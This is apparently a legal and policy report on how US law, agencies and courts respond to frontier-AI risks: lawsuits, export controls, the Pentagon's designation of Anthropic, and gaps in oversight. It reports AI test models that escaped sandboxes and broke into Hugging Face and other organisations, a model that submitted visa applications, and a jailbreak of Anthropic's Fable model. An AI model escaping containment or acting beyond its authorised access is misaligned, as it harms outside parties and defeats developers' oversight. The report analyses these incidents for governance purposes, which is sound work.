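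The order would also have to be specific. In 2018, the appeals court struck down the FTC's order against LabMD because the order required the laboratory to have "reasonable" security without saying what that meant. A judge could enforce a requirement to disconnect test machines from the internet or to hire an outside assessor, but a requirement to test models safely would probably fail because it is similarly vague.

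### The lawsuits by states and nonprofits

States and private groups have asked courts for much more than the FTC has.

| Plaintiff and date (2026) | Defendant | Main claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (June 1) | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and released it without proper safeguards | In state court; a request for a temporary injunction has been pending since September 28 |
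| A public-interest law group (September 29) | OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach was part of an unfair business practice | No ruling appears to be public |
| Eight states (October 14) | OpenAI | ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults | Separate cases in the states' own courts |
| Public Citizen and other nonprofits (November 12) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | Developing the most advanced models is an unfair business practice | In court in San Francisco |

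Florida's complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance as well as deceptive and unfair practices. It seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings.

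The case moved briefly to federal court before a judge sent it back to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found that complete preemption did not apply. That doctrine moves a case to federal court when federal law has entirely taken over its subject. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims. Under Florida's consumer statute, judges must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of Section 5, so an FTC decision about OpenAI could affect this case.

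Florida wants an injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. This voluntary pause weakens the case for an urgent order, but OpenAI alone would decide when to resume training.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, mostly over harm to people who used ChatGPT. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona says it encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. OpenAI replied that its version for teenagers reduces exposure to such material, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who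 use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That figure does not rebut the claims, which concern what happened to the others. Texas filed a similar suit in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Arkansas went further in its 73-page complaint, which cites the Hugging Face incident. The state asks the court to halt tests of OpenAI's most capable models until independent monitors have verified the company's precautions. It also asks for an order forbidding self-improving models unless OpenAI first shows that they would behave "in line with human values" (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

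These requests do not fit the claims very well. The states make an ordinary consumer-protection claim when they allege that OpenAI sold a chatbot as safe for teenagers while knowing that it was not. The promise was about the product that the injured people used. A judge who agreed could order better age checks, honest warnings and penalties. A ban on testing different models that no Arkansan has used goes far beyond that claim. The state uses the Hugging Face incident to support the ban, but it would still have to show a connection to consumers in Arkansas. A court would also struggle to decide when a model acts "in line with human values", since researchers have no agreed test for it.

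The states may get more from a settlement than from a judgment. In August, Meta ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company wanted to work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company", but a settlement with OpenAI, like Meta's, would bind only the company that signed it.

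In their November 12 suit against the industry, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). California's unfair competition law can apply to a practice that breaks no other law, and judges can issue injunctions under it. Its test for unfairness is less settled than the FTC's. Some California courts weigh the harm to the victim against the company's reasons, which leaves more room for claims about a small chance of disaster than the word "likely" in the FTC's test does.

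The nonprofits face two obstacles before a judge reaches that question. First, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, which might be enough for Public Citizen. Second, California judges can decline to apply the law when doing so would require them to regulate a complex industry. An appeals court declined for this reason in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a case about health insurance. A request to halt frontier development at five companies would invite the same response. The warnings by company leaders are useful evidence that the danger is real, but they do not establish which models a judge should stop or when work should resume.

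### Ferguson's suspicion of the developers

Ferguson interprets those warnings differently, as an attempt to limit competition. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals agree on one. A few days later, Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because they want "barriers to entry". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He later accused AI companies of trying to cause panic so that Washington would build a regulatory "moat" around them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that others in the administration took the same view.

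This argument is partly persuasive. A license that costs $50 million to obtain would be a small expense for OpenAI but could keep a start-up out of the market. If the leading developers agreed to slow down, they would also be agreeing to compete less, and the FTC enforces competition law as well as consumer-protection law. Investigating particular companies under Section 5 creates no barrier to entry, which may be why Ferguson prefers it.

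But a company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the danger is real. The incidents the FTC is investigating do not depend on anyone's motives for describing them. On September 28, OpenAI canceled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests. The cancellation was expensive for OpenAI and did not keep out its competitors.

As FTC chair in 2023, Khan insisted that existing law contained no exemption for AI. She has since asked Congress to help regulate AI. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure".

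## Can export controls and emergency powers restrain a frontier model?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreigners could not use two of its models without a license, and within a few hours Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The FTC's investigation of frontier developers has produced demands for documents and testimony, but it has not taken a model off the market.

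### How export-control law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export certain goods, software or technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the requirement through the Export Administration Regulations. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so emailing a blueprint abroad can be an export.

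An export can also happen inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in Ohio, the regulations treat the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

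BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check their products against it. It can also tell one company by letter that a particular export now needs a license. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. BIS has regularly used these letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China, and it does not publish them, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

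Suppose 10 million people in the United States use a chatbot, and 4 percent of them are foreigners on student or work visas. If BIS requires a license for use by any foreigner, blocking foreign internet addresses will not stop those 400,000 people, each of whom could cause an unlicensed export. Civil penalties can exceed $300,000 per violation, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. A company that has never checked its users' nationality could safely comply the same evening only by switching the chatbot off.

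### The reporting duty of 2023 and the model-weight rule of 2025

The government had tried two milder measures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president emergency powers over industry, including the power to collect information. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

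A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (adjustable number) for each token of training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need about 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer would have to report it. The threshold was easy to check, but it measured computing rather than danger, so a developer that learned to build an equally capable model with half the computing could avoid reporting it. The reporting requirement also gave officials no power to stop a release.

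BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. The reporting duty lost its basis when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

That same month, just before Biden left office, BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* said the administration had promised a replacement. When officials became worried about Anthropic's models a year later, they had neither the reporting duty nor a list entry they were willing to enforce, and instead used a letter.

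### What happened in June 2026

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary sharing of new models before release. The order disclaims any licensing regime and, as Just Security pointed out, invokes no statute that could support one.

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter. It covered Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that a researcher at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) and that Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it.

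The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could turn the model into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Both accounts could be partly true, because a method that reveals minor flaws in one demonstration might reveal serious ones elsewhere. The government does not appear to have published evidence that would settle the question.

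On June 26, the department relaxed the control by letter, allowing a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter said, without giving details, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. A June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored them on July 1.

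OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to the government. No legal order appears to have required this. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

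### Is using a model an export?

The June 12 letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on exports that might help the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for basing a worldwide license requirement on these grounds. The second is an odd basis for denying a chatbot to users in countries the regulation does not target, such as Canada.

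It is also uncertain what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities.

| Possible export | Argument for treating it as one | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | Users never receive them, so a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | They may contain information needed to develop a controlled item | The letter did not identify any such answers or items |
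| Any use of the model | Anthropic's safeguards might not stop dangerous answers | BIS has said in three opinions since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export |

The government needed the third theory to keep ordinary foreign users away from the models, but it is the weakest of the three. The Harvard Law Review essay considers a further argument for it, that a foreign developer could copy a model through distillation. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the controlled source code from it with great effort. If that possibility does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of copying should make a chatbot's answer one.

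In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The Commerce Department therefore probably exceeded its authority when it restricted ordinary use, although Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least "facially plausible".

No court appears to have decided the question. Anthropic complied instead of suing. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the control a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. The 2018 act also exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that people normally use to challenge an agency's decision. Challengers can still argue that a control is unconstitutional or plainly beyond the department's power, but such claims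 are harder to win.

### Licensing in practice

By October, some observers thought the voluntary system had become compulsory. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system. Conner, who works for a liberal think tank, had already made the argument in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The government had punished one developer and then decided when a second could release its model, so later developers would treat a request as an order, even though no single step had created a license requirement. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion.

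The government says that the framework is voluntary and that the June 12 letter responded to a specific danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the letter, unlike a license application, did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. But he also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

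That last remark is the best evidence for Conner's view, because a process is hardly voluntary if the government threatens those who decline it. The evidence that the process works as a regular system is weaker, because it comes mainly from two companies in one month, and OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release anyway.

Developers are worse off in one respect than they would be under an ordinary licensing system, where they would know the criteria. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner could not tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

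### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's response to advanced AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary.

Within days the force told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said the force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective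 action." At a meeting on October 15, the force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology, but it did not discuss new laws or rules.

The demand does not appear to rest on any statute, and the task force has announced no penalty for ignoring it. A task force cannot create a legal duty by issuing a warning. The government used the Defense Production Act to impose a reporting duty in 2023, but the task force does not appear to have invoked the Act. Companies still have reason to comply, because one of the task force's leaders heads an agency that is already investigating them.

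In mid-November, the force changed its approach and advised federal agencies to explicitly limit, for at least 12 months, the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials thought existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information.

This is sensible, since a developer that reports an incident also gives investigators evidence against itself. But the protection is limited. Each agency must decide whether to follow the advice, and an agency that promises not to act can usually reverse that decision. The federal advice also does not bind private plaintiffs or states such as Florida and Arkansas, which are already suing OpenAI.

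### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the fullest court test so far of using national-security powers against an AI developer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It believed that Claude could not carry out such warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

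On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The first measure would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, and the second would treat it as essential to national security.

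Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and the Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

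Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the designation on August 27 in its first full review, ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The statute Hegseth used concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin held that it covers covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The statute also required Hegseth to determine that milder measures would not work, but Lin found no sign that he had considered any. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

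The evidence against Anthropic was also weak. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic showed that it could not access its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and the government abandoned most of that argument. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic about a possible contract that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that it should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before the designation.

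Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A second designation, under a different procurement law, is before a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They do not appear to have issued a final ruling.

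The June export letter would be harder to challenge than the designation. Several of Anthropic's successful claims relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to export controls. The Commerce Department could also point to a specific jailbreak, while the Pentagon had little more than distrust. An urgent threat can justify acting without notice, and a jailbreak that produces attack code is more likely to qualify than a dispute over contract terms. But Lin's reasoning would still help a developer that could show a control was punishment for something it had said.

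### Speed against safeguards

If a public model were about to help thousands of people attack hospitals' computers, the government would need to act within hours, and the June letter shows that it can. None of the consumer, credit, employment or securities laws would have worked as quickly, and the FDA can keep a product off the market only if it is a medical device.

But the government used this power without a public standard. The letter became public only because Bloomberg published it on June 16. Two days later, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House members from each party asked the Commerce Department for its criteria and evidence, and whether it had tested competing models in the same way. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. That may have been justified if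 Fable's safeguards were unusually weak, but outsiders could not check whether they were.

Without a standard, it is also hard to tell whether officials restricted a model for security reasons or because of a grudge against its developer. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. This does not prove that the Commerce Department shared his motive, but the suspicion that it did would have been easier to dismiss if a published test had applied to every developer.

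The control was also a poor fit for the danger. It cut off American companies that used the models to find flaws in their own software, as well as Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped fix the jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable.

Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, also thought the episode strengthened the case for Congress to act.

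The Commerce Department could fix some of these problems without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that it use an existing temporary category on the control list to publish technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about. Developers could then check a model against them before releasing it, as chip exporters do with chips. But the thresholds would not settle whether using a model is an export. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

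## Where do existing powers fail against frontier-model risks?

The June 2026 export letter took two models off the market within hours, but it could do so only because foreigners were using them. Most other existing powers also depend on something besides danger, such as a misled customer, an investor or a medical purpose.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the legal research institute LawAI, concluded that the US government could not track and license frontier models without new legislation. It covered eleven groups of existing powers, most of which could support part of that oversight.

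The table tests the main federal powers against five risks. "None" means that no power appears to do what the column asks.

| Risk | Power that applies | Can it act before the harm? | Can the government get the facts? | Does the remedy fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uses a model for a cyber or biological attack | Criminal law against the attacker; export controls on foreign use | Only if police learn of the plot or the user is foreign | Yes, from the developer's records | It stops the attacker but leaves the model unchanged |
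| A model under test harms outsiders | The FTC's unfairness power; perhaps computer-crime law | Only if earlier incidents make another likely | Yes, once someone discloses the incident | Partly, if an order requires specific containment |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Criminal law against the thief | None | Partly, if the developer is a listed company | None |
| AI speeds up AI research inside a company | None over the research itself | None | Yes, if the government compels the information | None |
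| A company learns of a danger and stays silent | Deception and securities law, if silence makes a statement misleading | None | Only if the regulator knows what to ask | Partly, through a correction or penalty |

The table leaves out conditions in federal contracts. LawAI thinks courts would probably let the president require safety measures from AI companies that sell to the government, including measures that apply while they develop a model. This may be the most secure legal basis for preventive rules, but a company can avoid the rules by giving up the contracts.

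### A customer misuses a model

Using a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and using one to make a pathogen for an attack violates the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. The 1989 act also covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors can bring charges before anyone falls ill.

Neither law clearly requires the developer to make misuse harder. The 1989 act bans "knowingly" assisting an organization or foreign state with a biological weapon, and the government can sue to stop a violation. LawAI considers whether the government could use that power to block the release of a dangerous model, but finds no precedent. The word "knowingly" is a serious obstacle, because a developer with 50 million customers may be nearly certain that a few of them want to hurt people without knowing of any particular one.

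The Department of Health and Human Services controls the possession and transfer of certain dangerous pathogens under a 2002 law. LawAI cites an article arguing that the department could use this law to make companies that synthesize DNA check orders against a list of known pathogens. These checks would help whichever AI model an attacker used. A licensing requirement for general AI models would be much harder to justify under the same law, and LawAI expects courts would reject it.

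Export controls generally don't cover software published without restrictions, so they offer little protection once a developer has posted a model's weights online. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restricted speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. LawAI also considers weights easier to restrict than other software, because they control what a computer does and people cannot read them. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either kind of software.

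### A model under test harms outsiders

OpenAI turned off safeguards for a test and left its models one link to the outside, through a piece of software. The models found a flaw in that software, then carried out about 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in under two days. The FTC could treat poor containment as an unfair practice, but it would have to show injury to consumers. Prosecutors might instead use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a developer could face liability under the Act's provision on recklessness.

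The argument's weakness is that the access must be intentional, and OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the internet. The provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so recklessness is enough only for the damage.

No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system breaks into a computer by itself. Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents, but in both a person meant to reach the computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a program designed to spread through other people's machines, and in a 2021 case Porsche deliberately sent a software update to customers' cars. OpenAI meant its models to attack test targets, not Hugging Face.

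Anthropic's incidents would be even harder to prosecute. Its models entered the systems of three organizations because a configuration error had left test environments connected to the internet, which suggests carelessness rather than intent. British law may have the same gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* questions whether a 1990 act covers someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes such harm.

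The threat of prosecution could still change how developers run tests. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize computer-crime cases involving AI. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and why, because a documented risk assessment can be a defense against a charge of recklessness. But a company can carefully document a badly designed test, and there is no federal standard for how developers must contain a model.

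### Someone steals the weights

Someone who steals a frontier model would probably violate computer-crime and trade-secret law. But if the thief works for a foreign intelligence service, an American court is unlikely to try them. Even an arrest would not recover every copy, and an order to delete the model would bind only people whom the court could reach. The table therefore shows no fitting remedy.

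Prevention therefore matters most, but no general federal law requires a developer to protect its weights. The FTC's data-security cases concern customers' personal information, while weights are the developer's own property. President Biden's 2023 order made developers report how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked it.

A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies, but not private developers, to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Now that Anthropic's shares are trading, it would generally have to disclose a major theft, although the Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

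California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, fills part of the gap by making large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights. But they must report a theft as a safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's system is stricter, with a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as stolen weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

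### AI speeds up research inside a company

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 copies of an unreleased model to design experiments and write code for its successor, and its research goes twice as fast. The developer has sold nothing, misled nobody and damaged no one's computers.

The FTC would have no injured consumer to point to, and the FDA would have no medical device to regulate. The SEC could require accurate disclosure if the company were publicly listed. Anthropic was about to be listed when it disclosed that it had met its acceleration threshold. The Commerce Department could perhaps bar the company's foreign employees from using the model, but that would slow the research without making it safer.

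*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds a similar problem in newer laws on frontier AI. Many of their duties begin when a company puts a product on the market. An internal system can also change too often for a one-time assessment to stay accurate, and regulators know less about it than about a public product. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 passed and proposed AI laws and found that most could be interpreted to cover internal use, because "deploy" can mean more than public release. This interpretation helps little under the older statutes, which don't depend on the word "deploy".

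The government could at least demand information under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, or through an FTC study. It has seldom done so. According to LawAI, as of 2024 the Commerce Department's export bureau had last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994.

The Defense Production Act could also let developers slow down together. If the president approves a voluntary agreement that helps the national defense, companies that follow it have a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that such an agreement could set a pace for larger training runs. The antitrust exemption Dario Amodei has requested might therefore not need a new law. It would need the president's approval, however, and administration officials have called the request an attempt to limit competition. The president could not easily use the act to impose a slowdown. That would require directing a company's resources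 away from AI research, a use LawAI calls unprecedented.

California's SB 53 fills part of the information gap by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a law needs minimum standards for the assessments, because otherwise a company can reduce what it has to report by investigating less.

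### A company stays silent

Federal law punishes misleading statements more readily than silence. If a developer has said nothing about an unreleased model, the FTC and investors may have no statement to challenge. Makers of consumer products, by contrast, generally must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. This duty probably does not cover an AI model, especially one the company has never sold.

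A regulator can demand documents, but it first needs a reason to ask. Anthropic discovered its three incidents while reviewing old test records after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had not disclosed them, the incidents might never have become public.

SB 53 addresses this gap directly by requiring developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency-services office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term the same way. Arnold and Llerena explain that the definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

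The Hugging Face breach may not qualify. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. It would also be hard to prove that a break-in with limited financial damage showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states flatly that the law did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena's "arguably" seems safer, since the answer depends on facts OpenAI had not published.

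The EU may have a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the act's definition of a serious incident includes harm to property, where "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission has tried to solve this by covering cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines.

A state might learn little even from a reported incident. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require reports to include little more than the date and a short summary. They propose adding investigative powers so that officials could find out how the developer had secured the test and how long it took to notice the breach.

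### Loper Bright and major questions

An agency might try to fill these gaps by interpreting its old statute more broadly, but after *Loper Bright* judges no longer have to defer to its interpretation. They can still find the interpretation persuasive under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), depending on how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent.

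The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy would do poorly on that test. Its legal theory dates from 2026, and Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the agency has not clearly defined terms such as "objectivity" and "best output". An ordinary false-advertising case would hardly be affected, because the FTC would be applying settled law.

*Loper Bright* also limits agencies that want to regulate less. If the EEOC adopts the Justice Department's view that a hiring test can be a "business necessity" because it is convenient, a judge can disagree. The ruling's effect on export controls is less certain because the Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export controls from that act.

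The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle to licensing. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to move electricity generation away from coal. It held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of such economic and political importance.

An FTC rule declaring it unfair to release any frontier model without the agency's approval would almost certainly fail. The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for rules of vast economic significance. This rule would rest on a general phrase from consumer law and affect an industry that attracted more than $100 billion in private investment in 2024. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a licensing system, and conclude that Congress would have to create such a system.

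A case against one developer over one break-in would be much safer. LawAI suggests that the FTC could use a series of settlements to build "something resembling a licensing regime", as it did with data security. A company that settles gives up the major questions objection. The system could therefore last for years without a judge's approval, then collapse when one developer refused to settle.

Mark and Scher also doubt that the Defense Production Act can support AI regulation, because Congress meant it to secure supplies. LawAI considers similar objections to Biden's reporting duty legally weak, and it has the better argument on reporting, since the act expressly lets the president collect information. Mark and Scher's objection is much stronger against using the act to approve models.

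### Jarkesy and jury trials

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the SEC seeks a civil penalty for fraud, the accused has a right to a jury trial. The SEC had imposed the penalty in this case through its own administrative judge.

If an investment adviser like Delphia refused to settle an AI-washing case today, the SEC would have to go to federal court to fine it for fraud. A trial takes longer than an in-house proceeding, and a jury might have to evaluate technical evidence about what a model could do. This requirement doesn't prevent settlements, which is how most of the SEC's AI cases have ended. It also matters less to the FTC, which already goes to court for most civil penalties.

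*Jarkesy* could affect orders to delete models. The Court stressed that a civil penalty is meant to punish. An order to delete a model that still reveals people's data looks more like an injunction, which normally carries no right to a jury. But if the FTC defended deletion as a way to deter other companies, that would strengthen a defendant's argument that the order is a punishment.

### Trump v. Slaughter

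President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, although the FTC Act let presidents remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected commissioners for more than 90 years. The majority reasoned that the president must be able to control the FTC because it exercises executive power when it writes rules, decides cases and sues companies.

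The ruling gives the president much more influence over the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. He could dismiss commissioners before they voted to sue a developer he favored, or press them to pursue one he disliked. This concern is realistic because a federal judge found in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. There is no public evidence that anyone has steered the investigation this way.

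The majority's view has an advantage for AI policy because voters can hold one president responsible for what the FTC, the SEC and the Commerce Department do, and a president can make them work together. But the same control lets each new president reverse the agencies' policies more quickly.

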